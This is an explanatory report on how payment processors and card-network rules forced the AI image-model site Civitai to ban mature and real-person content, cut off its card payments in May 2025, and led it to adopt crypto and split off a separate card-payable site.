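# Civitai's 2025 Dispute with Payment Processors and Its Loss of Card Payments

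## How Civitai earned money and why card companies had power over it

Civitai is a website where people share AI models that generate images and can pay to run them online. In 2025, payment companies pressed it to restrict sexual content and depictions of real people. Civitai tightened its rules in April and May but still lost card payments in late May, and turned to cryptocurrency, bank transfers and gift cards. Card payments resumed in October 2025, but only on a separate version of the site without mature content, meaning sexual or other adult material, which many sources call NSFW.

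### What Civitai sold

Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, founded Civitai in 2022 for users of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone can download and modify. *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, a late 2023 piece by the journalist Goldman, reported that Civitai had grown from four people and fewer than 100,000 users to a staff of 15 and 10 million unique visitors a month. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $5.1 million investment, according to the technology news site 404 Media.

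Maier told Goldman that most users come for LoRAs, small add-on files that let an image model generate a particular person, character or style. Someone with the base model and a good graphics card can download a LoRA and generate images at home without paying Civitai.

Civitai earns money from its own image generator, which opened in September 2023. Users pay for images there mainly with Buzz, an on-site currency. The site also sells memberships, which in 2023 cost $5 a month and came with some badges and early access to new features. It took donations that year as well.

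The generator is also expensive to run, because every image uses computing time. In 2023 Civitai relied on an outside company, OctoML, which produced the images on Amazon's servers, and users were already making 3 million images a day. It would be hard to cover a bill that grew with use for long from a $5.1 million investment. Civitai needed a steady flow of small payments from strangers, and cards are well suited to that. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that when Civitai lost card payments in May 2025, users could no longer buy Buzz or start new memberships. Those were the two main things Civitai sold, though downloads stayed free.

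The share of mature content on the site is disputed. 404 Media had cited 60 percent, based on 50,000 images. Civitai told Goldman that this figure dated from June 2023, before the generator's launch, and that less than 20 percent of posted content was "PG-13" or above.

### One card purchase, step by step

Suppose a user buys $5 worth of Buzz with a card. Civitai, the merchant, sends the card details to its payment processor, the company that handles its card transactions. The processor can block a single payment that looks fraudulent, but it has more power over the account as a whole, because it chooses which merchants to serve and its contract can set stricter rules than the card companies require.

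The processor passes the request to an acquirer, the bank that accepts card payments for the merchant. Some processors are acquirers themselves. The acquirer can also refuse a merchant, and it has more reason to than the processor, because it is accountable for what the merchant does. In the June edition of its rulebook, Mastercard (2026) holds the acquirer "itself responsible" for any merchant's failure to follow Mastercard's standards.

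The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, links the banks and sets the rules. It does not see the picture that a user wants to make. Visa says in its current policy statement, *Combatting illegal activity*, that it cannot see the specific goods in a transaction. The network does receive a four-digit code for the merchant's line of business. Buzz fits badly into this system because a buyer can spend the same balance on a landscape or on pornography, and may not have decided which when paying.

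Last, the buyer's bank checks the account and approves or declines the payment. The buyer can still dispute the charge later, and if the bank sides with the buyer, it reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback. The money comes from the acquirer, which recovers it from the merchant if the merchant still has it. Mastercard forbids merchants from making buyers waive their right to dispute charges, and it allows acquirers to hold back part of a merchant's takings as a reserve.

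Chargebacks also bring fines. According to PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026), since April 2026 Visa has charged $8 for each fraud or dispute case once a merchant's rate reaches 1.5 percent. Acquirers face lower limits, with charges of $4 a case from 0.5 percent and $8 from 0.7 percent. An acquirer that breaches its limit passes the charge on to every merchant above 0.5 percent, so a few merchants with high rates can cause others to be charged.

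Fines over content are far larger. Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 bans transactions that are illegal or that, in Mastercard's "sole discretion", may damage its goodwill. Mastercard may charge the acquirer $200,000 for each merchant that breaks the rule. If the acquirer can prove that the violation began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice, Mastercard may instead charge $2,500 a day.

A small merchant brings in little by comparison. Stripe, one of the largest online processors, charges a standard 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, or 44.5 cents on a $5 sale. It would need about 450,000 such sales to collect $200,000 in fees, and the buyer's bank and the card network would take their shares out of that. A payment company could therefore decide on financial grounds alone that Civitai's account is not worth keeping.

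Legal risk falls first on the merchant and on users who make unlawful images, but officials have begun to scrutinize payment companies too. In an August 2025 letter, Attorneys General Coleman of Kentucky and Campbell of Massachusetts urged payment platforms to prevent their "own complicity" in sexual deepfakes. A footnote cited 404 Media's article on Civitai's loss of card payments. The letter was a warning and did not establish liability.

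### How a network's rule reaches a merchant

Civitai did not need a contract with Visa or Mastercard to fall under their rules, because the networks write their terms into other companies' contracts. In its guide to the Visa Integrity Risk Program, Visa (2023) requires every acquirer to sign a written agreement that binds the merchant to Visa's rules and allows Visa to limit or end the agreement, even though Visa does not sign it.

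Mastercard works through the acquirer in much the same way. If it learns of a violation anywhere on a merchant's site, it may notify and fine the acquirer, which must then "promptly cause" the merchant to stop. The merchant hears of this from its processor and may never speak to the network directly. Valve, which owns a game store, complained of this in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025).

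Mastercard's rules gave acquirers a financial reason to act quickly against banned content. Under the February edition of its *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), which preceded Civitai's loss of card payments, an acquirer owed no fine if it found and stopped a violation before Mastercard did. If Mastercard found it first, the acquirer could still have 75 percent of the fine waived if it employed an approved monitoring firm, or 25 percent if it didn't, but only if the activity stopped within two business days. That deadline left an acquirer little time to hear out a merchant who thought the rule didn't apply.

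The merchant may pass the rule on to its own users. Patreon, a membership platform, tells creators of adult content in its *Payment Processors’ Adult/18+ Requirements* that payment companies require it to check their identification, and that creators must keep signed consent forms from any real person they show. To avoid the identity check, a creator can remove the explicit work and move to the general category.

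### The rules on adult content

Both networks permit card payments for legal pornography, on conditions. Verdeschi (2021), in *Protecting our network, protecting you*, announced Mastercard's on 14 April 2021, explaining that anyone with a phone could now upload content and that sellers needed stronger controls. Acquirers would have to certify that each seller of adult content had those controls in place. By February 2025 the requirements for sites with user content came to this:

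- The merchant accepts uploads only from people whose age and identity it has verified against a government ID.
- Uploaders verify the age of everyone depicted and keep their written consent, both to appear and to be published. If other users can download the content, the consent must cover that as well.
- The merchant reviews everything before publication.
- It resolves complaints within seven business days, and takes content down on appeal if it cannot establish the depicted person's consent.
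- Each month it reports flagged content and complaints to its acquirer, which must be able to get Mastercard a login for anything behind a paywall.

Visa's conditions are similar, though it allows only five business days for complaints.

Mastercard's requirements cover any adult merchant whose users "upload or generate content", which is broad enough to include an image generator, though Mastercard plainly had filmed performers in mind. The requirements produce odd results on a site like Civitai, where an invented character has no age to verify and nobody to sign a form. A LoRA of a real actress does involve someone whose consent matters, but the uploader very likely never asked for it. Reviewing content before publication is also a heavy demand on a company of 15 people whose users make millions of images a day, even if they post only a fraction of them.

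Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 still had no explicit wording on AI in the rulebook of 3 June 2025, less than two weeks after Civitai lost card payments (Mastercard, 2025). The rule banned the sale of "patently offensive" images without serious artistic value, with nonconsensual sex and the sexual exploitation of minors among the examples, along with anything else Mastercard deemed unacceptable. The June 2026 edition extends the ban to images "generated by artificial intelligence or other algorithmic means" and adds "the unauthorized synthetic depiction of a real person's likeness" as an example. That wording doesn't require the depiction to be sexual, although the example is in a list of things Mastercard considers patently offensive.

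No one can point to a specific Mastercard ban on AI likenesses that Civitai broke in May 2025, but the older rules were broad enough to cover the site. In 2023, 404 Media reported that OctoML executives said their company was generating images for Civitai that "could be categorized as child pornography".

Visa's bans on nonconsensual sexual content and child sexual abuse material now also cover computer-generated content. According to Feebeck (2026), in *What You Need to Know about VIRP Updates*, Visa began enforcing updated standards in late 2025 that require acquirers to classify AI-generated adult content under code 5967, the same code as other adult content.

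Feebeck writes for LegitScript, a firm that monitors merchants for payment companies. Such firms can interpret the card networks' rules more broadly than the networks' own summaries do. LegitScript treats a merchant that mainly sells fictional depictions of nonconsensual sex as noncompliant. Feebeck's earlier article, *Deepfake; Real Risk* (2025), explained that the firm reports AI image generators as an elevated risk even if they advertise nothing adult, because outsiders can rarely tell whether the safeguards work. LegitScript sells services to address the risks it describes, but its clients decide whether to take on a merchant, and they pay for these warnings in order to act on them.

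### What the high-risk label changes

Fewer companies can serve a business once it counts as an adult merchant. Visa's 2023 guide puts adult content in the top risk tier, along with gambling, pharmacies and dating services. An acquirer needs Visa's approval for that category before it solicits a customer. The acquirer must pass a financial review and an assessment of its controls, then register each merchant and vouch for it again every year. Mastercard also requires registration. In early 2025, an acquirer that failed to register a merchant risked a fine of up to $10,000, and if it still refused after a notice, fines could eventually reach $25,000 a month.

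*Visa's VIRP Puts Merchants in the Spotlight*, from the high-risk processor Segpay, put Visa's registration fee at $950, up from $500, plus an extra charge on US transactions of 0.1 percent and ten cents each. On a $5 purchase, the extra charge is 10.5 cents, on top of ordinary processing fees.

Mastercard raised its fees for specialty merchants after the Civitai dispute. *New and Updated Specialty Merchant Registration Program Fees* (2025), a Mastercard bulletin covering the United States and several other regions, doubled the yearly fee per merchant to $1,000 from May 2026 and added a charge of 0.1 percent plus two cents per transaction from June. It also introduced a licence fee of $50,000 a year for any acquirer with specialty merchants. An acquirer that prefers not to continue must drop all of them. The licence fee gives a bank with only two or three adult merchants a good reason to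 leave the business, because it can't spread the cost as a bank with hundreds can.

From January 2026, Mastercard also requires new merchants' websites to be scanned before their first transaction and requires later monitoring to include members-only areas, according to LegitScript's *Navigating Changes to Mastercard’s Merchant Monitoring Program (MMP)* (2025).

A merchant cannot avoid these requirements by keeping an ordinary business code, because using the wrong code is a violation. Its remaining options are to qualify with a high-risk processor or to remove mature content from what customers can buy by card. High-risk processors serve businesses that others refuse, usually with higher fees and closer checks.

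### Stripe, then Paddle

In September 2023, 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Civitai collected its payments through Stripe, whose published policy prohibited "pornography and other mature audience content". In a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses said Stripe had banned them. Stripe did not answer 404 Media's questions. In a later article, 404 Media found that Stripe was still processing Civitai's payments, even after adding language about AI-generated content to its policy.

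Stripe either had not looked closely at Civitai or did not consider a site for sharing models an adult business. Either way, Civitai had ordinary card processing only as long as no payment company reconsidered.

Civitai announced a new payment provider on 30 August 2024 (Civitai, *Paddle*, 2024). The change added PayPal and Alipay but removed several other options, including Link, Stripe's own wallet. Civitai did not name the previous provider, and the only reason it gave for the change was a smoother checkout. Buyers of Buzz and memberships now completed their payment in a new tab on Civitai.green, the version of the site without mature content.

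The announcement is not evidence that Paddle was the processor that left in May 2025. In the almost nine months between the two events, payment companies issued an ultimatum in January 2025, and Civitai could have changed providers again.

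## The content rules of April and May 2025

### The January ultimatum

Civitai's users did not learn of the January ultimatum until 13 October 2025. In a post called *Civitai Green Gets an Upgrade*, Civitai (2025) gave the payment processors' terms as "Remove NSFW entirely or lose the ability to process payments." By this account, neither better moderation nor a smaller amount of mature content would have satisfied the processors.

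Complying would have removed much of the site's content. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected metadata on 40 million images posted to Civitai. Based on the site's own ratings, the share they counted as mature rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. Their count seems to include everything above PG, so the pornographic share was lower. Even so, their figures are hard to reconcile with the much lower one that Civitai gave Goldman in late 2023.

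The ultimatum is known from Civitai's own account, and by October the company had a reason to dramatize it, because it was asking users to accept new limits on the free Buzz they earned. But its community manager, Alasdair Nicoll, had already said in April that Civitai could drop mature content, move it to a separate site closed to visitors from some countries, or take only cryptocurrency. Each option would have separated mature content from the main site's card payments, so Nicoll's statement fits the later account well.

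Civitai did none of these in April. It banned particular kinds of mature content and kept the rest, which could not meet a demand to remove all of it. The rules were also meant for other processors. On 20 May, Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) described them as "required just to initiate discussions with specialist payment processors", meaning high-risk ones. In the same post, Civitai conceded that the rules had not satisfied its existing processor.

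### What Civitai banned in April and what it hid

Civitai changed its rules on 23 April 2025. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it now prohibited depictions of:

- incest
- self-harm
- fetishes involving bodily excretions, such as urine, vomit, menstruation and diapers
- "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis
- firearms pointed at people

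Civitai was more lenient with models and images that depict real people. It demonetized them and made them harder to find, but did not yet remove them.

The rules were therefore stricter about invented characters than about real people. They banned a drawing of a hypnotized elf but allowed a LoRA trained on a living actress. A company whose main concern was harm to victims probably wouldn't have set those priorities, so it seems more likely that Civitai was working from someone else's list. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), Civitai's November review of the year's moderation, came close to confirming this. It said that in April the company had to add several content categories "to meet the needs of payment processors".

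The same review described how Civitai put the categories into effect. At the start of 2025 it relied largely on text patterns covering 18,000 concepts and their variations, and an engineer had to work on each new problem. In March it added AI models that examine the generated images themselves. Software from the company Moonbounce let its policy staff write a rule, test it on hundreds of images and correct it without waiting for engineers. Civitai said the April categories took hours to introduce instead of weeks.

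Some users responded by copying what they expected to lose. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, tracked 23,947 image models advertising content that at least one large model-sharing site prohibits or restricts. More of them date from April 2025 than from any other month. Of the April models, 62 percent were on an outside archive, and 79 percent of those appeared there on 24 April, the day after Civitai changed its rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' developers may have been choosing a more permissive site. But every model they found on that archive is a copy of one hosted elsewhere, so a bulk import by archivists seems at least as likely.

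The rules did not noticeably reduce new uploads to Civitai. Wang and colleagues counted 451 new models of this kind in April and 446 in May. But their definition includes a lot of sexual content that Civitai still allowed, so the steady count doesn't mean that users were ignoring the bans.

When it became clear in May that card payments would stop anyway, other users asked why Civitai didn't restore the old rules. Civitai replied that this "would immediately close the door to future credit card options."

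### The ban on real people

Civitai had always prohibited nonconsensual sexual images of real people. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025), published by 404 Media, explained that the site nevertheless allowed models that could be used together to make such images. One user could upload a LoRA of a YouTuber, and another could upload a model for a particular sex act. Anyone could download both and combine them on their own computer, where Civitai had no control.

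People also broke the rule on the site. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 "bounties" that ran from October 2023 to January 2025. In a bounty, a user offers Buzz to whoever best fulfills a request. Of these bounties, 323 asked for a real person's likeness, and in 24 of those the requester had attached example images that Civitai rated R or higher. These were few, but a payment company has more reason to worry about bounties than about free uploads, because Buzz bought with a card could become the reward for an explicit deepfake.

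Downloads were the larger problem. In January 2025, Wagner and Cetinic counted 33,804 add-on files that Civitai had tagged as depicting a real person, about 15 percent of all the add-on files on the site. They identified 8,243 of the people depicted. Actors were the largest group, and adult performers were the second largest among women. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reported a similar total, over 34,000, across Civitai and Hugging Face, a much bigger company that runs a general site for sharing AI models and datasets. The overwhelming majority were on Civitai.

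On 22 May, Civitai moved from hiding this material to removing it. *Policy Update* (2025) applied to any depiction of a real person, "regardless of context or rating", whether the person was a celebrity, an influencer or a private individual. It also covered fan art of a fictional character if the picture showed the actor. Civitai gave the example of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Uploaders would keep access to their own files for a short period.

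There is a technical case for applying such a broad rule to LoRAs. A LoRA's rating describes the sample images its uploader chose, and a LoRA whose page shows only red-carpet portraits can still be used to make pornography of that person. This argument doesn't apply to finished images. Removing a PG picture of Harrison Ford in a fedora does little to prevent sexual abuse, although a blanket rule does spare moderators from judging each picture.

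Automated systems have to recognize the person a model depicts, and Maiberg pointed out that they would not be able to detect models of people who aren't famous. The ban was therefore likely to help private individuals least, though they are also the least able to get such material taken down.

### Whether the law required it

Civitai called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the work that week. It also cited the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed on 19 May, and the European Union's AI Act.

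The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms that host user content must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and they had until May 2026 to set up a removal process. The act does not cover non-intimate images, such as one of a clothed Indiana Jones, and it does not mention AI models. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing tools for making nonconsensual sexual images as of July 2025.

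The AI Act required less. Under Article 50, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the result is artificial, which implies that some deepfakes will remain legal. Companies that provide image generators must also mark their output so that software can detect it. Neither duty was due to start before August 2026.

European law has since become stricter on sexual deepfakes. In July 2026, Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* quoted the nonprofit AI Forensics as saying the EU was moving toward a ban on "nudification" apps, which make clothed people appear naked. Such a ban would be much narrower than Civitai's rule, which came more than a year before the report.

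If Civitai described their terms correctly, the payment partners required the ban and set a deadline in that week of May. Neither law required the ban or set a deadline that week. Civitai put the payment condition in the second paragraph of its announcement, so Wagner and Cetinic gave it too little weight when they wrote that Civitai had framed the decision mainly as regulatory compliance.

The laws may still have mattered indirectly. A processor considering Civitai as a client in the week of the signing had good reason to ask for more than the statute required. Consent was probably part of the concern, since Civitai said it was working with industry partners on ways to verify consent, which might eventually allow some likeness models to return.

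### Who made the demands

Civitai didn't name any company in these posts. It referred to "payment processors", "some payment companies" and "specialist payment partners", and Maiberg also referred to an unnamed provider. Many users and some of the press blamed Visa and Mastercard.

There is a reasonable case for blaming Visa and Mastercard as a background cause, since a processor that acts against a merchant may well do so because it fears the networks' fines. But this doesn't show that either network ever looked at Civitai, let alone issued an ultimatum.

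An order to remove all mature content goes further than the card networks' rules but matches Stripe's published policy, so it more likely came from a processor enforcing similar terms than from the networks.

The April list was also more specific than Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7. The rule's ban on images of nonconsensual sex might cover hypnosis, but its examples did not include diapers or firearms. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the rule left much to Mastercard's discretion.

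Most likely, Civitai's existing processor or processors wanted all mature content removed, while the specialist firms were willing to discuss a site with mature content if it first banned content depicting real people and certain fetishes. It is less clear which group the April rules were meant to satisfy. Maiberg described them as an attempt to comply with requests from the provider that later cut Civitai off, while Civitai emphasized the specialists.

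Civitai also gave inconsistent accounts of how much safety mattered to payment processors. In May it attributed the coming cutoff to a "policy choice, not anything users did". In October it said that its safety measures were strong and that "the very nature of open AI model sharing" made even high-risk processors nervous. A month later, it credited better moderation with persuading Stripe to process payments for its site without mature content. A processor could be nervous about open model sharing and still be persuaded by better moderation, but the payment companies have not given their side, so it's impossible to say how much Civitai's record on content depicting real people counted against it.

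### What the ban achieved

At first the ban disrupted the production of nonconsensual pornography. Five days after the announcement, Maiberg reported that members of a Telegram channel devoted to it were urging one another to save models of real people, but were finding that many were already gone. One prolific creator there complained about the removals. Volunteers had begun an archive when Civitai first disclosed the pressure from its payment provider, but Civitai removed many models sooner than they expected, and one volunteer said that many thousands could no longer be backed up. Maiberg doubted that the disruption would last, since the original creators could upload their models elsewhere.

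In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. The reporter worked from a list of deleted models Wagner and Cetinic had supplied. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, well above the number of tagged files the two researchers had counted in January. The difference may be due to later uploads, or to the list counting each version of a model separately.

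On these figures, about a tenth of the deleted models had appeared on Hugging Face within two months. The number of surviving copies must be higher, because the archivists were still working in July and nobody can count the copies on private computers or in private chats. Still, a copy on a stranger's hard drive is much less useful to someone who wants to make a deepfake of a colleague than a model on Civitai was. Civitai had displayed these models with sample pictures in one searchable place, and the site drew at least 12 million visitors a month in late 2024.

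Wang and colleagues found that 997 models removed from Civitai were still reachable through one archive in 2026, or 12 percent of the models they had identified there. This doesn't show how many likeness models survived, because the study covers every kind of restricted content and only about 4 percent of its models depict real people.

Hugging Face did little at first and did not respond to 404 Media, which found that the uploaders had given the models generic names that hid their purpose. Hugging Face's policy prohibited sexual content "created without explicit consent" but did not expressly prohibit models of real people. That distinction makes some sense, since someone might want the two re-uploaded models of Vladimir Putin for satire, but most of the re-uploaded models depicted female celebrities.

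Transformer, a publication about AI, then looked at models that could not be excused as satire. Their file names explicitly referred to pornography of particular actresses, and one model was for sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, replied that the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report it. Hugging Face removed some of the models after Transformer sent a list, but by 24 July others were still up and it had not banned the most prolific uploaders. Hugging Face was relying on outsiders to find the material, which works poorly when uploaders disguise it.

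A year later, Hugging Face was still hosting tools for sexual deepfakes. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a July 2026 study by AI Forensics. In that study, seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and only 3 percent of the tools had any moderation. Someone who can undress the woman in a photograph doesn't need a LoRA trained on her, so the obstacle Civitai created in May 2025 probably matters less now.

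## The loss of card payments and what replaced them

### The cutoff in May

Civitai told its users in May 2025 that card payments would stop on Friday the 23rd. 404 Media reported that the announcement went up on Monday the 19th, while Civitai's own post is dated the 20th. Time zones may explain the difference, since Monday evening in Boise is already Tuesday in Universal Time.

Users had even less time than Civitai had promised, because the processor "pulled out a day early, without warning," according to a note Civitai added to the post on Thursday 22 May. In the same week, Civitai banned depictions of real people to keep other processors interested.

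LA Weekly quoted Maier as saying that the provider had told Civitai it did not want to support platforms that allow AI-generated explicit content, and that Civitai had decided to look for another processor instead of removing that content. Maier would not name either company while negotiations continued. This is the most direct account of the processor's motive, and it fits the January ultimatum, though it comes from Civitai rather than the processor. LA Weekly also suggested that the processor was protecting itself in case the Take It Down Act passed, but President Trump had already signed the act by then, and Maier's statement didn't mention it.

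Maier said that Civitai was already "onboarding a specialist high-risk processor" and that service would continue without interruption. In its announcement, however, Civitai said it was still talking to providers and was keeping its new content rules because those talks depended on them. It still predicted that card payments would be "back next month." They came back in October, through Stripe instead of a specialist, and only for the version of the site without mature content.

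Civitai did not explain why the processor left early. Its own advice to users may have contributed, though this is a guess. Civitai was urging them to buy large packs of Buzz and a full year's membership by card before Friday. If the site had then closed, many of those buyers would have disputed the charges, and the acquirer would have had to pay whatever it couldn't recover from Civitai. A processor about to drop a client had little reason to take on another year of risk in the last week.

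Civitai told users that it had "months of runway" and that payments to creators would continue unchanged. But in the same post, it warned that creators would probably earn less while less Buzz was entering the system. Creators who qualify for its Creator Program share a pool of money whose size depends on the previous month's revenue, and Civitai expected the June pool to be somewhat smaller.

### Paying without a card

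Annual memberships were available immediately, letting members pay for a year in advance by card and still receive Buzz every month. Monthly members who did not switch would revert to a free account at their next renewal. They would also lose access to files in their Vault, Civitai's storage for members, although Civitai extended the usual grace period from 30 days to 60.

The annual plan brought Civitai cash when it needed it, but Civitai then owed those members a year of Buzz and would have to pay for the computing when they spent it. The plan could not replace monthly card sales for long, and because the processor left early, anyone who had waited until the last day could not buy it.

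Civitai planned to accept major cryptocurrencies within days. It used NowPayments, a company that takes cryptocurrency payments on behalf of merchants. A buyer who owned no coins first had to get some, usually from an exchange, and then send them to the address shown at checkout. Exchanges and blockchain networks generally charge fees, and a fixed fee is a much larger share of a $5 purchase than of a $50 one. The payment is also final, which protects the merchant from chargebacks but means that a buyer who makes a mistake can't ask a bank to reverse it.

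Civitai still accepted crypto payments in September 2026 and was still fixing problems with its deposit page, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Civitai's weekly lists of changes. The page sometimes left the minimum deposit blank, so a buyer could easily think there was no minimum. Anyone who sent less than the minimum could not get the money back.

In the same week, Civitai fixed a fault that could leave buyers without any of the Buzz they had paid for. Trying again didn't help because the software had recorded the purchase as complete. The fault was not specific to crypto, but card buyers could at least have disputed the charge.

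Civitai also promised to let US users pay by ACH, the system American banks use to move money directly between accounts. The buyer authorizes a withdrawal, and the payment doesn't go through a card network, so Visa's and Mastercard's content rules don't apply. The merchant still needs a bank, and usually a processor, that will accept its business.

When Civitai changed providers in August 2024, it listed ACH bank transfers among the methods that existing subscribers could keep using. If it had to build a new ACH checkout in May 2025, the departing processor had probably handled more than cards. Civitai expected the new checkout to be ready the following week. But its October list of what it had tried since the cutoff named gift cards, "crypto experiments" and a service called ZKP2P, and left out bank transfers, so ACH either never became an important source of money or did not last.

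With a gift card, the buyer pays a seller for a code and redeems it on the merchant's site. The seller can accept ordinary cards through its own processor, so gift cards are the easiest substitute for someone who has only a bank card. But the seller usually keeps a share of the price, and for a company in Civitai's position, the seller's processor may object once it learns what the codes buy.

ZKP2P is a marketplace where people buy cryptocurrency from one another using payment apps. Its guide for new users lists Venmo, Cash App, Revolut and Wise. The buyer connects a crypto wallet or signs in with an existing account, such as a Google account, and sends money to a seller through one of the apps.

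The buyer must then show that the payment went through. According to Bankless's *Onramping in Private*, the buyer picks the payment from a list of recent transactions and waits about 30 seconds while the software generates a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that the buyer paid that doesn't reveal the information behind it. The buyer then signs a final transaction and receives USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. Bankless's writer had sometimes paid no fee on amounts as small as $5, though fees could rise with larger amounts.

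ZKP2P was cheap, and payment companies would have struggled to block it because Venmo would see one person paying another and could not tell that the money was meant for Civitai. But a user who wanted a few dollars' worth of images had to set up a wallet, pay a stranger and then make a second payment in cryptocurrency. Most casual users were unlikely to bother. Civitai mentioned ZKP2P in October only as something it had used in "survival mode."

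### The fall in buyers

Civitai published one measure of the damage. In April 2025, 29,500 users bought Buzz, and in September 13,800 did, a fall of 53 percent.

The 53 percent drop was in the number of buyers, and Civitai's revenue may have fallen by less. People willing to learn to pay in cryptocurrency were probably already heavier users, and fees and minimum deposits gave them a reason to buy more at a time. If the remaining buyers spent twice as much on average as the April buyers had, income from Buzz sales would have fallen by about 6 percent. The count also appears to leave out memberships.

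The loss of cards can't explain all of the fall either. Some people who bought no Buzz in September had stocked up in May, as Civitai had encouraged them to do, and annual members were still receiving Buzz each month. April is at least a better starting point than May, when the rush before the cutoff would have inflated sales.

Civitai was also offering less by September. The ban on depicting real people had removed tens of thousands of models, and the April rules had ended several kinds of mature content. Over the summer Civitai blocked visitors from the UK because of the Online Safety Act, which requires sites with pornography to check users' ages. Then Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content from 31 July. Civitai announced in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it was removing Stability's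 core models from its generator. Each of these changes could have reduced the number of buyers even if cards had still worked.

The loss of card payments was probably still the largest cause. It affected buyers in every country, whatever they wanted to make, while the UK block affected one country and the content rules affected people with particular interests. But Civitai gave figures for only two months, too few to show how the decline unfolded. A sharp drop in June followed by a partial recovery would be strong evidence that the payment problem was the main cause, while a steady decline through the summer would suggest that the other changes mattered more.

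In a month when the site took no cards, 13,800 people still bought Buzz. The substitute payment methods kept a much narrower business going.

### Civitai Green and the three kinds of Buzz

Card payments returned on 13 October 2025, on Civitai Green. Green had been a filtered view of the main site. It now had its own memberships, its own program for paying creators and its own currency, which users could buy by card through Stripe. From then on, Civitai had three kinds of Buzz:

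| Buzz | How users get it | What it can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Buy it by card, or earn it when others spend Green Buzz on their models | Images without mature content on Civitai Green |
| Yellow | Buy it by other means, or earn it from tips and from others' use of their models | Images on the main site, including mature ones |
| Blue | Earn it free through activity and rewards | Images without mature content on either site |

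With Buzz divided into colors, Stripe could now be sure that Green Buzz bought by card would not pay for a mature image. The separation continued after the first purchase because creators received the same color that users had spent.

The change was hardest on people who made mature images with free Blue Buzz, which could no longer pay for them. Civitai said the restriction was necessary for card payments and would also deter people who used free Buzz to test how much harmful content they could get past its safety systems. The first reason makes sense because Blue Buzz worked on both sites. Without the restriction, rewards from the site that took cards could have paid for pornography on the site that didn't.

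Civitai's separation was only partial. A membership on either site gave access to both creator programs, so someone could pay for a Green membership by card and use it to earn money from mature content on the main site. Users could still spend Blue Buzz on training LoRAs, which Civitai classed as "SFW infrastructure work." That description is generous, because people could later use those LoRAs to make mature images.

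Civitai has since tightened the rule on training. According to Releasebot, by October 2026 Civitai was warning users of its training tool who had no membership that they would have to pay in Yellow Buzz if their training data included mature images.

### Why Stripe came back

Civitai's announcement presented the new arrangement as an act of defiance. The company wrote that it had spent nine months asking processors for permission and that now "we're building around it." Green was to be a first step toward "deCivitai", a network in which anyone could run their own version of the site under their own rules, so that no payment company could shut it all down.

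Seven weeks later, Civitai gave a different explanation for Stripe's service, saying it "happened because our moderation pipeline became a competitive advantage" and that compliance partners could see how much control Civitai had over its content. By then, Civitai was using software to scan images, prompts, comments and usernames, and to look for the faces of celebrities. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, helped it detect abuse material.

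Civitai also relied on its users to rate images for maturity, through a game called Knights of New Order that it had introduced in May 2025. It was receiving millions of ratings a month, which helped it correct the software's mistakes. Players earn little in return. Under the version released in November 2026, an ordinary Knight earns one Buzz for every four correct votes.

Both explanations are incomplete. "Building around" the system is an odd description of a return to Stripe, whose published rules had prohibited pornography all along. Civitai removed mature content from Civitai Green, as the January ultimatum had demanded, and got card payments back there, so users could pay by card only on the processors' terms.

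But better moderation can't have been enough by itself. Civitai had added AI checks of generated images in March and the rating game in May, yet its processor left that month and no high-risk processor replaced it over the summer. Stripe served only the site without mature content, but it should have been willing to serve the main site as well if moderation had been the main obstacle.

The most likely explanation is that card payments depended on both separating the content and moderating it. Separation made card payments possible, but Civitai could not have offered Green to a cautious processor without moderation that made its ratings believable. A site that promises to keep out mature content has to recognize it reliably among millions of images, many of them from users who have an incentive to rate their own work too low.

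The two posts also had different purposes: the October one asked users to accept a restriction, while the November one promoted Civitai's moderation work.

### The split of April 2026

In October 2025, Civitai promised that civitai.com would remain its "freedom-first platform" and that this "hasn't changed and won't change." But in April 2026, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, it moved mature content off civitai.com to a new address, civitai.red. *6 Sites Like Civitai* attributes the move largely to pressure from mainstream payment processors. In response, another developer, LykosAI, updated Stability Matrix, its program for managing image models, so that links to mature content on Civitai open on civitai.red.

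In October 2025, Civitai had left its original site unchanged and put a restricted version at a second address. It later moved the restricted version to its well-known address, civitai.com. New visitors there now see a version that a card processor can accept, and people who want mature content have to go elsewhere.

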